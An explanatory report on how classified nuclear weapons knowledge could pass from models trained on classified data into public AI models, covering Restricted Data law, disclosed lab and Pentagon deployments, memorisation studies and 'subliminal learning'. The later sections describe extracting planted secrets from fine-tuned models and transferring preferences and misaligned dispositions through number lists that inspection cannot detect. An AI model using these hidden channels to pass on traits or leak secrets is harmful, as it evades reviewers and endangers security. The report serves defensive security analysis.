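# How classified nuclear weapons knowledge could reach public AI models

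## Which AI models work with classified nuclear data, and what would count as contamination?

Large language models are programs that learn to produce text by training on large amounts of it. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and xAI sell access to their models, and some developers, including Meta, publish models that anyone can download. Since 2025, scientists at the three US nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) have also had access to OpenAI models on a classified supercomputer, and US officials have spoken of training models on classified data. A single company may eventually supply both a model that has learned nuclear secrets and a model open to the public, and use some of the same staff and software for both. Secrets could then pass from the classified model to the public one. Nobody has publicly reported such a leak, and the evidence on how one might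 happen comes from experiments with harmless data.

### What the law treats as secret

US law puts nuclear weapons information in a separate category called Restricted Data. The category dates from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, according to the Department of Energy's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* (2018), a guide for people who review government documents. The current definition is in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* entry defines the category as all information concerning "the design, manufacture, or use of atomic weapons", the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy.

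An official classifies most government secrets after judging that their release would damage national security. Restricted Data needs no such judgment, because the statute covers everything within its subjects until the government removes it. Section 142 of the Act (*42 U.S.C. § 2162*) governs removal. It requires the Atomic Energy Commission, whose authority the Department of Energy now holds, to determine from time to time which data can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security". A new fact about weapon design is therefore "born secret", meaning that it is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it and whether or not anyone has marked it as classified.

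Courts have not settled how far this doctrine binds private citizens. In 1979 the Department of Energy sued *The Progressive*, a magazine, to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb that Howard Morland had compiled from public sources. A judge granted a temporary injunction, but the case left the question open, and no court has tested the doctrine since. On a literal reading, the doctrine would also cover a sentence a language model generates about weapon design, even before anyone reads it.

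Restricted Data is not declassified automatically, unlike ordinary national security information, which is classified under an executive order. Documents that contain only the ordinary kind are declassified at a set date or event unless an agency exempts them. The Department of Energy's guide also allows only the department's own reviewers to declassify Restricted Data, and the department's 2018 rule on *nuclear classification and declassification* in the Federal Register bases this on authority that the Act gives it across the whole government. The Pentagon therefore could not remedy a leak of weapon design information by declassifying it afterwards. It does share responsibility for a neighbouring category, Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name. Congress created that category in 1954 for information on the military use of nuclear weapons.

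### Where a model keeps what it has learned

Suppose a biscuit company keeps its recipes secret, including the eleven-minute baking time for its ginger biscuits. The company buys a language model, called the base model, from a vendor who has never seen the recipes. The model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that together determine which word it is likely to produce next. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) defines weights as "the parameters that represent the model's learning".

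If someone asks the base model how long the ginger biscuits bake, it will guess, perhaps ten or twelve minutes. The company then fine-tunes a copy of the model, which means training it further on the recipe archive. Each time the training software feeds in the recipe, it adjusts the weights so that "eleven" becomes a little more probable after "ginger biscuits bake for". After enough repetitions, the copy answers correctly. The recipe's trace is spread over many weights that also carry everything else the model can do, so there is no line of text in the file that somebody could find and delete.

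Long training runs crash, so engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals and restart from the last good one. *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) lists the need to keep a persistent training state among the lessons of large runs at the weapons laboratories. It puts the weights of one 70-billion-parameter model at about 130 gigabytes, which would fit on a portable drive. Any checkpoint saved after the software first used the ginger recipe may contain some of that recipe.

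The biscuit company could also leave the base model's weights frozen and train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, on top. An adapter takes up far less space than the full model and is useless alone, but anyone who attaches it to the right base model gets the recipe-trained behaviour back. A model's lineage is the record of which base model, data, training steps and checkpoint were used. When the data are state secrets instead of recipes, the fine-tuned copy is a classified derivative, and its lineage may be the only thing that distinguishes its files from many similar ones.

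### Answering, retrieving and training

A model can work on secret material without learning any of it. The biscuit company might run the vendor's model on its own closed network, where an employee types in the recipe and asks for the quantities for five hundred biscuits. The model uses the recipe to compute an answer, but its weights don't change. In a new conversation without the recipe, its answer would again be a guess of ten or twelve minutes.

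In a retrieval system, the employee doesn't have to type the recipe. Software searches the archive for passages that match the question and adds them to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The weights again stay unchanged. The secrets remain in the archive and in the search index that the software builds from it. The company can control access to each document, so an employee without permission to see the ginger recipe gets an answer drawn from other files.

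Only training puts classified information into a model's weights. It also removes the ability to limit each user to the material they are cleared to see, because everyone who can query the model is using one that learned from the whole archive. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that if the whole department used one such model, personnel could obtain information above their clearance.

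The laboratories still have reasons to train models on their documents. Retrieval works only where the software can reach the documents, and the laboratories cannot easily share theirs with one another. Carlson says they aim to share the model without sharing the data. A model trained on a specialist field may also handle its vocabulary and ways of reasoning better than one given a few passages at a time.

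The three arrangements are distinct at any given moment but become less distinct over time. A system that only answers questions still produces prompts, replies and user ratings, and a retrieval system routinely copies passages from classified documents into its prompts. If someone keeps those records and later trains a model on them, the content enters that model's weights.

### What the laboratories and the Pentagon have disclosed

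The laboratories' best-documented use of a commercial model began with a partnership that Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on January 30, 2025. OpenAI would install its o-series models, which reason in steps before answering, on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer. The laboratory would then move Venado to a classified network and share it with Livermore and Sandia. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* adds that Microsoft would help with the deployment and that OpenAI researchers with security clearances would review selected uses and advise on safety. The arrangement therefore included, from the start, OpenAI employees who may see classified work.

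The models were running by August 28, 2025. That day, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the weapons laboratories, listed the study of plutonium ageing and guardrails against biological threats among Venado's tasks (NNSA, 2025). These tasks are consistent with a model that answers questions with its weights unchanged. The announcement neither mentions fine-tuning nor rules it out.

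Los Alamos also has a retrieval system called Terrier, described in *Fetching for knowledge* (Bartman, 2026). It is a chatbot on the laboratory's classified network that searches more than two million documents, some of them from the closed Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made plutonium cores for warheads. Users ask about weapon design or production, and Terrier responds with results from the documents. The team had to make sure that users had both the clearance and the need to know for the files they reached. Cataloguing the collection by hand would take a person about 2,000 years, by the programme manager's estimate, so Terrier's language models also summarise the documents, pick out keywords and extract other descriptive data. The laboratory therefore holds a growing body of model-written text about classified weapons documents. Bartman does not name the models or their makers.

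On June 30, 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment, built with Amazon Web Services, for information at the Secret/Restricted Data level. It is the first cloud authorised to process such information across the whole nuclear weapons enterprise, and it connects laboratories, plants and other sites that had worked on separate systems. It will also host the agency's first work under the Genesis Mission, a national programme for AI in science launched by presidential order in November 2025. Because it brings together Restricted Data, shared tools and AI projects, the environment would be a natural place to train a model, though NNSA has not said that it will train one there.

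Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in NNSA's simulation programme, told Sandia Lab News in December 2025 that the agency would need a lasting ability to "train, and consistently retrain, AI models with our classified datasets". He spoke in the future tense, which suggests that this was not yet routine. Each round of retraining produces a new derivative with its own checkpoints.

The Pentagon's plan became public in March 2026, when *MIT Technology Review* reported that the department was discussing secure environments where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* reproduces the passage. Training would take place in an accredited data centre, with a copy of the model. The department would own the data, though company staff with clearances might in rare cases see them.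 The magazine's source was a US defence official speaking on background, and the Pentagon had not commented on its training plans by the time of publication. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* adds that the department would first test the models on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images, and that commercial models had until then read classified data without being trained on them.

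None of this concerned nuclear weapons specifically. The report's examples were surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, which would normally be national security information rather than Restricted Data. The plan is evidence that a large customer wants classified derivatives and that vendors may build them, but it is weak evidence about Restricted Data.

News since March has been about which vendors the Pentagon uses. OpenAI had already agreed in February to run its models on the department's classified networks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks*, it would embed engineers alongside government staff on classified projects. In September 2026, Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that about 90 per cent of the department's classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to other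 companies' models, after a dispute over how the military might use Anthropic's. She calls the models on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform, "government-tuned". Tuning can mean anything from changed instructions to further training, and she does not report which it was or what data any training used.

The contracts might settle such questions, but little of their text is public. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages that its publisher, *The Intercept*, obtained through a lawsuit. The pages cover July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and many are heavily redacted. One contract reflects OpenAI's classified deployment, but the government had not yet produced equivalent contracts for the other companies.

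The public does not know whether anyone has trained a commercial model on Restricted Data. The Decoder's account suggests that the Pentagon had not done so by March 2026, but the weapons laboratories belong to a different department. The closest hint about the laboratories is in Carlson's August 2026 slides on Chandler, a prototype based on downloadable models from Meta and Nvidia. The slides list "actual data from three labs" as training material but do not give the data's classification. Such training may have happened without any announcement. Outsiders can establish only that the models, data and computers are now in place, and that officials have said they want to combine them.

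### What contamination would require

Mehta's warning concerned users inside the Pentagon. According to Engadget's summary of his view, the information would not go public because the trained models would be separate versions made for the military. That is a reasonable starting point, because the public model stays uncontaminated if neither the military version nor anything derived from it leaves its network, however much the military version has learned. But outputs, logs, files and people also move between a vendor and its government customer, and keeping the two versions separate does not by itself control that movement.

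Contamination is the presence in a public model of classified information that came from a classified derivative or from its use. For that information to reach a member of the public, five things have to happen in order:

1. The content enters a classified derivative through training, or enters the logs of a model that people use on a classified network.
2. Something that carries the content leaves the classified system: a file, a data set, a log or a person's memory.
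3. Another model takes it up, usually because a developer trains on it or starts from weights that already contain it.
4. The content survives whatever training comes afterwards, which may overwrite it or teach the model to refuse questions about it.
5. Someone can draw it out by questioning the model or by examining its weights.

In the biscuit example, the leak is complete when the vendor's public chatbot answers a stranger's question about ginger biscuits with "eleven minutes" because the company's recipe reached its training data. If the chatbot says eleven because many published recipes do, nothing has leaked. The same distinction applies to weapons information. A public model that works out a correct design fact from physics textbooks may have generated Restricted Data under the born-secret doctrine, but it is not contaminated, because nothing came from classified sources. If a military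 model gives a soldier an answer above his clearance, that is a different kind of security failure, since the model was never public.

Whether the test should include the fifth step is debatable. A fact that no known method can extract does no immediate harm, but published weights cannot be withdrawn and extraction methods improve. A security officer might therefore reasonably treat a model as contaminated after the fourth step.

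Five conditions in a row look reassuring. Write *p*₁ for the chance of the first step and *p*₂ to *p*₅ for the chance of each later step given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance that one particular fact gets all the way through is then

*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅.

If every factor were one in ten, *p* would be one in 100,000. But an archive contains many facts. If *N* facts each ran this risk independently, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, or about 63 per cent for 100,000 facts. These figures are invented, and the risks are not independent, because facts in the same checkpoint would leak together. A misplaced file could release thousands at once, while years of careful handling could release none, so an average leakage rate would be a poor measure of the danger. Still, because the factors are multiplied, reliably blocking any one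 step would prevent a leak through this chain.

There are six plausible routes along it, and they differ mainly in what crosses the boundary at the second step.

- In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate the outputs of another, so a classified derivative in the role of teacher could pass on part of what it knows.
- A classified derivative could write synthetic data, meaning training text or test questions produced by a model, and a reviewer could approve them for release without noticing what they reveal.
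- Prompts, ratings and usage records from a classified network could reach the vendor as feedback and end up in the training data of its next product.
- An engineer could take a checkpoint of a classified derivative for an ordinary one and build a public model on it.
- Someone could merge an adapter trained on classified data into a public model's weights, which is a matter of adding one set of numbers to another.
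- Engineers with clearances go back to their employer with what they remember, and could put some of it into a public model's training data without copying a single file.

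## How much of its training data does a fine-tuned model keep?

Distillation, synthetic data, reused checkpoints and merged adapters all start from the weights of a classified derivative, so they can pass on only what those weights contain. Many passages in the training data leave too little trace in the weights for anyone to recover, but the model can repeat others. Storing specific content from the training data in the weights is called memorisation, and how much a model memorises depends on the data, the model and the training method.

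### Wording, facts and skill

After training on the recipe archive, the biscuit company's model might reproduce the ginger recipe word for word, which is called verbatim recall. It might also retain a fact without the exact wording, and answer "eleven minutes" to a question that isn't in the archive. Or it might get better at writing biscuit recipes, with sensible times and quantities, without retaining any of the company's own recipes. Researchers call this generalisation.

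Restricted Data covers information in any wording, so a fact that a model can paraphrase matters as much as a copied page. Many tests look only for copied text because software can easily check for it. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, found up to twice as many possible cases of memorization when they also counted near-copies and passages with the same meaning.

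A fine-tuned model may also be able to state a fact without being able to reason from it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C, then asked questions such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Models trained repeatedly on one statement of a fact could often repeat it but not draw the conclusion. These models scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher when graders accepted any answer that contained the fact than when graders required the right conclusion. With 24 varied examples of each fact, the gap shrank to 3 or 4 points. An archive that describes the same component in decades of reports and test records would probably supply some of that variety by itself.

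### What makes a fact stick

Repetition has the clearest effect on how much a fine-tuned model keeps. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 secrets (email addresses and phone numbers) in training data, each between one and 50 times, and fine-tuned four small models for three passes. They then gave each model the text that came just before a secret and checked whether it produced the secret. A one-billion-parameter Llama model reproduced 16 per cent of the secrets that appeared five times, 64 per cent of those that appeared ten times and 95 per cent of those that appeared twenty times. A Gemma 3 model of the same size reproduced only 8 per cent at twenty appearances, but 62 per cent at fifty. The number of repetitions that makes a secret recoverable therefore differs between models, so a laboratory could not assume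 that a number safe for one model is safe for another.

A model can still retain partial information about something that appears only once in its training data. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, planted random eight-digit numbers in the data and measured how many bits of each the model had stored. Each bit halves the number of candidates left to guess from, and a full number takes 26.4 bits. When a number appeared once in the data, the model had stored 4.5 bits of it on average after three passes over the data, which would cut some 90 million candidates to about 4 million. It stored 18.9 bits when a number appeared four times and 23.8 when it appeared sixteen times. The gains shrink as the number of appearances rises, a pattern that *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) also reports for verbatim text.

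Larger models memorise more. Li and colleagues compared two versions of Meditron, a medical model, on clinical guidelines from its training data. The version with 7 billion parameters reproduced runs of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) in 10 per cent of trials, and the version with 70 billion did so in 22 per cent.

More passes over the data help only up to a point. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) trained a small Llama model for 100 passes over the same documents. The model's prediction of the text improved and then levelled off, but its ability to answer factual questions peaked between the third and fifth pass and then collapsed.

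How much a model keeps also depends on the training objective. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model the correct answer and adjusts the weights towards it. Reinforcement learning rewards good answers that the model produces itself, so it cannot reward a secret number that the model never guesses. Tan and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning stored 92 per cent of the information in planted two-digit codes, while reinforcement learning stored none. Reinforcement learning did store some information about training examples whose answers the model already produced often. A laboratory that wants a model to learn its documents would therefore have good reason to choose supervised fine-tuning, which is also more likely to store secrets.

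Engineers can suppress memorisation with differentially private training, which limits how far any one example can move the weights and adds random noise to each step. Noor and colleagues recovered no secrets in 9,600 attempts from models trained this way, even at fifty repetitions. However, the Llama model's accuracy fell from 79 to 47 per cent on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The method also works against a classified derivative if the model is meant to learn particular facts from particular documents.

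### Continued pretraining, full fine-tuning and adapters

A developer who trains a model on an archive chooses the form of the data and which weights to change. In continued pretraining, the model trains on raw documents and learns to predict each next token, as in its original training. Supervised fine-tuning uses questions or instructions paired with answers. Either method can change all the model's weights or only an adapter, which is a small set of added weights. Engineers call supervised fine-tuning that changes all the weights full fine-tuning.

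Medicine offers the closest public parallel to a classified archive, because hospitals also train models on specialised and confidential records. Li and colleagues tested Me-LLaMA, a 13-billion-parameter model whose developers had continued its pretraining on hospital notes. Given the opening of a note, it reproduced a run of 30 tokens in 15 per cent of trials, compared with 0.1 per cent for a smaller general-purpose Llama 2 model. Models fine-tuned on 10,000 patient records from Yale's hospital system reproduced 3,192 items of protected health information. Later fine-tuning on other medical tasks did not reliably remove memorised content, and up to 87 per cent of what was memorised in continued pretraining survived it. Much of the copied text was harmless, though. The researchers checked 400 long passages copied from clinical guidelines, and 192 were the same website disclaimer.

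Training on raw documents is a poor way to teach a model facts it can use. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) calls standard continued pretraining ineffective on small private collections, partly because a model may need thousands of examples of each fact. This is compatible with the ten or twenty repetitions in the experiment by Noor and colleagues, since completing a familiar sentence is much easier than answering a new question about it. Developers address this by having another model rewrite the documents. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on recent research papers and graded their answers out of ten. On a Llama model, adapters trained on raw text scored 3.2, while those trained on question-and-answer pairs written from the same papers scored 5.9. The rewriting that makes a derivative useful to weapons scientists would also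 make it a better store of classified facts.

The usual kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves a weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix *W* contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, so the adapter adds only 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 weights for that matrix.

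Researchers disagree on how far this restriction prevents memorisation. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, found almost no copying from LoRA, even when each training sample appeared twenty times. With full fine-tuning at that level of repetition, more than half of a small model's outputs paraphrased the training data. But Wang and Li had the models write from an empty prompt and attached adapters only to the attention layers, which relate words to one another. Noor and colleagues supplied the words that preceded each secret and adapted the feed-forward layers as well. Tan and colleagues found that feed-forward adapters stored about 1.5 times as much as attention adapters of the same size in one small model, and more than four times as much in another. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) reports that LoRA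 did not stop models from memorising names and identity numbers over 20 passes. Even if an adapter reveals little to someone who asks at random, it is weak protection against someone who already knows part of a document.

### The capacity of the weights

None of these experiments gives an upper limit. To find one, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues had to separate memorisation from generalisation in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025). A model that correctly answers "What is 2 to the power of 100?" may have stored the answer or calculated it. They therefore trained models on random tokens, which have no pattern to learn, so any improvement in prediction must come from storage.

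Each training sequence had 64 tokens, drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. One token therefore carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, and a sequence *x* carries 704. A trained model that gives the sequence probability *p*(*x*) needs −log₂ *p*(*x*) bits to encode it, so the amount it has memorised is

*m*(*x*) = 704 + log₂ *p*(*x*).

If a sequence contains 704 bits of information and the model needs only 100 bits to encode it, the model has stored the other 604. Morris and colleagues added up these amounts over ever larger data sets until the total stopped growing. For a model with 6.86 million parameters (weights), the total levelled off at about 25 million bits. Models of different shapes stored an average of about 3.6 bits per parameter, and doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised that average only slightly.

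Other experiments give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, based on synthetic facts, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 in a similar experiment with random labels. Tan and colleagues measured 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter for adapters, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning of the same small model.

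These rates allow a rough comparison between a model and an archive. Suppose a laboratory has a corpus of 150 million tokens, and each token carries 3 bits of information that the base model could not have predicted. Llama 3.1 8B, a downloadable model from Meta, has 8 billion parameters. A rank-16 adapter on all its linear layers (the weight matrices in its attention and feed-forward parts) has about 42 million parameters.

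| Item | Size | Assumed rate | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 8 billion parameters | 3.6 bits per parameter | about 3.6 GB |
| Laboratory corpus | 150 million tokens | 3 bits per token | about 56 MB |
| Rank-16 adapter | 42 million parameters | 3.6 bits per parameter | about 19 MB |

On these assumptions, the corpus would take up less than 2 per cent of the full model's capacity. Even at 0.8 bits per parameter, the model could hold the corpus about fourteen times over. The adapter could hold a third of it. At 2 bits per parameter, the adapter could hold a little under a fifth, which is still enough room for about three million random eight-digit numbers.

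These figures are upper limits. The 3.6 figure comes from small models that Morris and colleagues trained from scratch on random data for a million steps. An 8-billion-parameter model's weights are already full of what it learned from trillions of tokens, so new facts have to compete with old ones for space. Real fine-tuning also runs for far fewer steps. Back and colleagues found that a rank-32 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model could not reliably hold an invented phone book of 64,000 tokens after 1,500 training steps. The phone book was less than 1 per cent of what the capacity measurements would allow.

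### Why size does not show which facts a model holds

The measured capacities of a full model and of an adapter small enough to email are both too high to rule out large leaks without knowing what the training data contained. The measurements also don't show which facts are stored.

The usual measures of training are little better. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, found adapters that predicted a text almost perfectly on average but could not recite it. A few hard-to-learn tokens caused the failures, and one wrong token early on disrupted everything after it. In the biscuit recipe, "eleven" could be such a token, so the model could learn every line except the secret one. It could also get the baking time right but make mistakes in the rest of the recipe.

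A fine-tuned model's performance on its intended task also doesn't show what it memorised. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) describes 129 fine-tuned copies of an OpenAI open-weight model that all sorted bank customers' questions with 91 to 94 per cent accuracy. What such models memorised depended on which secrets the researchers planted, when these appeared in training and what text surrounded them. Noor and colleagues tried to use the models' probabilities to predict which secrets they could extract. Across all four models together, the best of their three measures scored 0.69, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

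A wrong answer does not prove that a model has lost a fact. O'Neill and colleagues trained a model on twenty facts, one after another. Training on a fact increased the probability that the model assigned to the original statement. In the 54 cases where the model ended up failing every question about a fact, a median of 69 per cent of that increase remained. A security officer deciding whether a checkpoint or adapter may leave a classified network should therefore assume that it could contain any fact in its training data, including facts that it fails to give when asked.

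## Can a model pass on what it knows through outputs that never mention it?

Even if a laboratory never lets a checkpoint or adapter of a classified derivative leave its network, people could take out text that the derivative has written, and a developer could train another model on it. A reviewer might catch a classified fact if the text states it. But experiments since 2025 have shown that a model can acquire a trait from text that never mentions it, such as a preference for owls from lists of numbers. It is much less clear whether specific facts can pass between models in the same way.

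### Learning from text and learning from probabilities

In distillation, one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). Companies mostly use it to give a small, cheap model some of the abilities of a large one.

The simplest version uses sampled text. The teacher writes answers to a set of prompts, and the student trains on those answers as it would on any other text. Training minimises a loss, which measures how badly the student predicts the teacher's words:

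*L* = −Σₜ log *S*(*y*ₜ).

Here *y*ₜ is the token the teacher generated at position *t*, and *S*(*y*ₜ) is the probability the student assigns to it given everything before it.

A language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary before it picks one. That full list is a soft label, and a developer who can run the teacher can train the student on it. Suppose the biscuit company's fine-tuned model has reached the gap in "bake for … minutes" and assigns 90 per cent to "eleven", 6 per cent to "ten" and 4 per cent to "twelve". Sampled text contains only one of these words, but the soft label includes all three probabilities, even when the text says "ten". Someone who reviewed only the text could therefore approve a data set whose soft labels reveal the baking time.

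For soft labels, the loss compares the teacher's probabilities *T*(*v*) with the student's *S*(*v*) over every token *v* in the vocabulary. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, use the standard form, which developers add up over all positions in the text:

*L* = τ² Σᵥ *T*(*v*) log [*T*(*v*) / *S*(*v*)].

The loss is zero when the two lists agree. The temperature τ controls how much the less likely tokens count. If *z*ᵥ is the raw score that the teacher gives to token *v*, then

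*T*(*v*) = exp(*z*ᵥ/τ) / Σᵤ exp(*z*ᵤ/τ),

and the student's probabilities follow the same formula. A temperature of 2 turns the biscuit model's 90, 6 and 4 per cent into about 68, 18 and 14. As the temperature approaches zero, only the most likely token keeps any probability, and the soft label carries no more information than a single word.

### Owls in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues called the hidden transfer of traits *subliminal learning* in a 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published the work in April 2026. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the experiment and repeats part of it. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. A filter discards any answer that is not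 a properly formatted list. The student, which is the same model without the instruction, trains on the remaining lists and then answers neutral questions, such as which animal is its favourite. A control student trains on lists from a teacher that had no instruction, which shows how much of any change comes from training on numbers alone.

In the replication, each teacher wrote 30,000 answers and each student trained on 10,000 of them. In one test, the teacher was instructed to favour Donald Trump. Its student named him in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with about 0.06 per cent for the control student. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate at which Qwen2.5, a downloadable model with 7 billion parameters, named the favoured animal rose from 1.1 to 30.7 per cent for owls and from 0.6 to 48.1 per cent for whales. Results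 varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 16 and 30 percentage points.

Cloud and colleagues also transferred both preferences and harmful dispositions through computer code and written-out reasoning. Liu and colleagues repeated the transfer of harmful dispositions with number lists, and the share of misaligned answers from their Qwen student model rose from zero to 29.5 per cent.

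The teacher's preference is hard to detect by inspecting the lists. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from the control lists, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also describes the patterns as invisible to human inspection.

The transfer mostly fails when teacher and student come from different base models. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found almost no transfer from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Qwen. Liu and colleagues tested all nine pairings of three downloadable models. To give each pairing a good chance, they used the student's probabilities to pick the 10,000 lists most characteristic of an owl-loving model. The table gives the percentage of answers in which each student then named the owl.

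| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama | 1.0 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| Gemma | 2.1 | 0.8 | 29.3 |

Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a much simpler network that recognises handwritten digits. It has one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs that stand for nothing. The teacher learns to recognise digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did and learns only to match the teacher's three extra outputs. In the version that Kitkana and Arora describe in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), the student trains on 60,000 images of random noise. It can then recognise digits, although it never trained on a digit or a label. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports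 that the student in Cloud and colleagues' experiment was more than 50 per cent accurate, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Kitkana and Arora repeated the experiment from 100 random starts and got 55 per cent on average, with single runs between 26 and 76 per cent.

### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues explain these results with a theorem about one small training step. Let teacher and student both start from weights θ₀, and let training change the teacher's weights by a small amount *a*. Write *f*(θ) for a model's outputs on some harmless prompt, and *J* for the matrix of derivatives that gives the effect of each weight on those outputs at θ₀. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Ja*. If the student minimises half the squared difference,

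½‖*f*(θ) − *f*(θ₀ + *a*)‖²,

the gradient at θ₀ is approximately −*J*ᵀ*Ja*. A training step of size η goes against the gradient, so it changes the student's weights by

*b* = η*J*ᵀ*Ja*.

The dot product of the two changes shows whether they point in broadly the same direction:

*a* · *b* = η*a*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Ja* = η‖*Ja*‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length cannot be negative, so this step cannot move the student in the opposite direction to the teacher's change, whatever the harmless prompt was. Soft labels add another matrix between *J*ᵀ and *J*, but it cannot make the product negative either.

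A model with two weights, *u* and *w*, shows how this could carry a secret. Suppose *u* holds the secret and the model's answer to a harmless prompt is *u* + *w*. Training on the secret raises the teacher's *u* by 0.1, so its harmless answer also rises by 0.1. The student trains only on that answer. One step with a learning rate of η = 0.5 raises both of its weights by 0.05, so it matches the teacher's answer exactly and also picks up half of the teacher's change in *u*.

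A student from a different base might have *w* − *u* as its harmless answer. To raise that answer by 0.1, the same step adds 0.05 to *w* and subtracts 0.05 from *u*. The student imitates the teacher just as well, but its *u* has moved the wrong way. The theorem's guarantee depends on both models' outputs responding to their weights in the same way, which is why it matters that the models start from the same base.

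The theorem covers only the first step of training, and real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora checked the later steps in the digit network. In 78 per cent of them, the student's update pointed at least slightly in the direction that improves digit recognition. The average alignment was about 0.0075, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Removing that component from each step cut the student's accuracy to 10 per cent, but the student still matched the extra outputs about as well as before.

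The formula also suggests that the student receives only the part of the teacher's change that affects its outputs on the training prompts. If *Ja* is zero, nothing transfers. An instruction to love owls plausibly shifts many outputs a little, but a fact about one component may affect hardly any answers except those about that component. If so, lists of numbers would carry almost none of that fact. Experiments would be needed to show how closely this holds in a large model.

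### How robust the effect is

Several groups have studied how a trait passes from one language model to another. Schrodi and colleagues traced the transfer to rare "divergence tokens", positions at which teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), leaving these tokens out of training mostly removes the transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* argues that an instruction such as "you love owls" works much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. The same paper found that this account does not extend to the digit network, where the student's accuracy stayed near 10 per cent when only the network's constant terms could change.

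Liu and colleagues found that the effect builds up slowly. They scored each list by how much more probable it was under the owl instruction than under neutral instructions. A list's score correlated only weakly with its immediate effect on the student, between 0.05 and 0.27 in their four settings. When they trained separate students on lists with high, middling and low scores, the correlation after 200 steps was between 0.77 and 0.85. The effect comes from thousands of small changes to the student, so no single list would look suspicious.

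Replications differ on how general the effect is. Van der Weijden and colleagues found it strong in Qwen, weaker in Google's Gemma and nearly absent in Ministral, a model from the French company Mistral. But when the teacher preferred elephants, dogs or tigers, the Qwen student named that animal less often than the control student did. The effect also appeared when the teachers wrote chess moves instead of numbers, although it was usually weaker.

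Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, are the most sceptical. They found that the transfer peaked at an intermediate adapter size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. One Qwen student named the wolf in 50 per cent of answers with the standard opening instruction from its training and 13 per cent without it, compared with 9 per cent for the untrained model. Nief and colleagues found no transfer in Llama 3.1. Liu and colleagues report an average of 18 per cent for owls in the same model family, but their standard deviation was larger than that average, which suggests that a few runs produced most of the effect.

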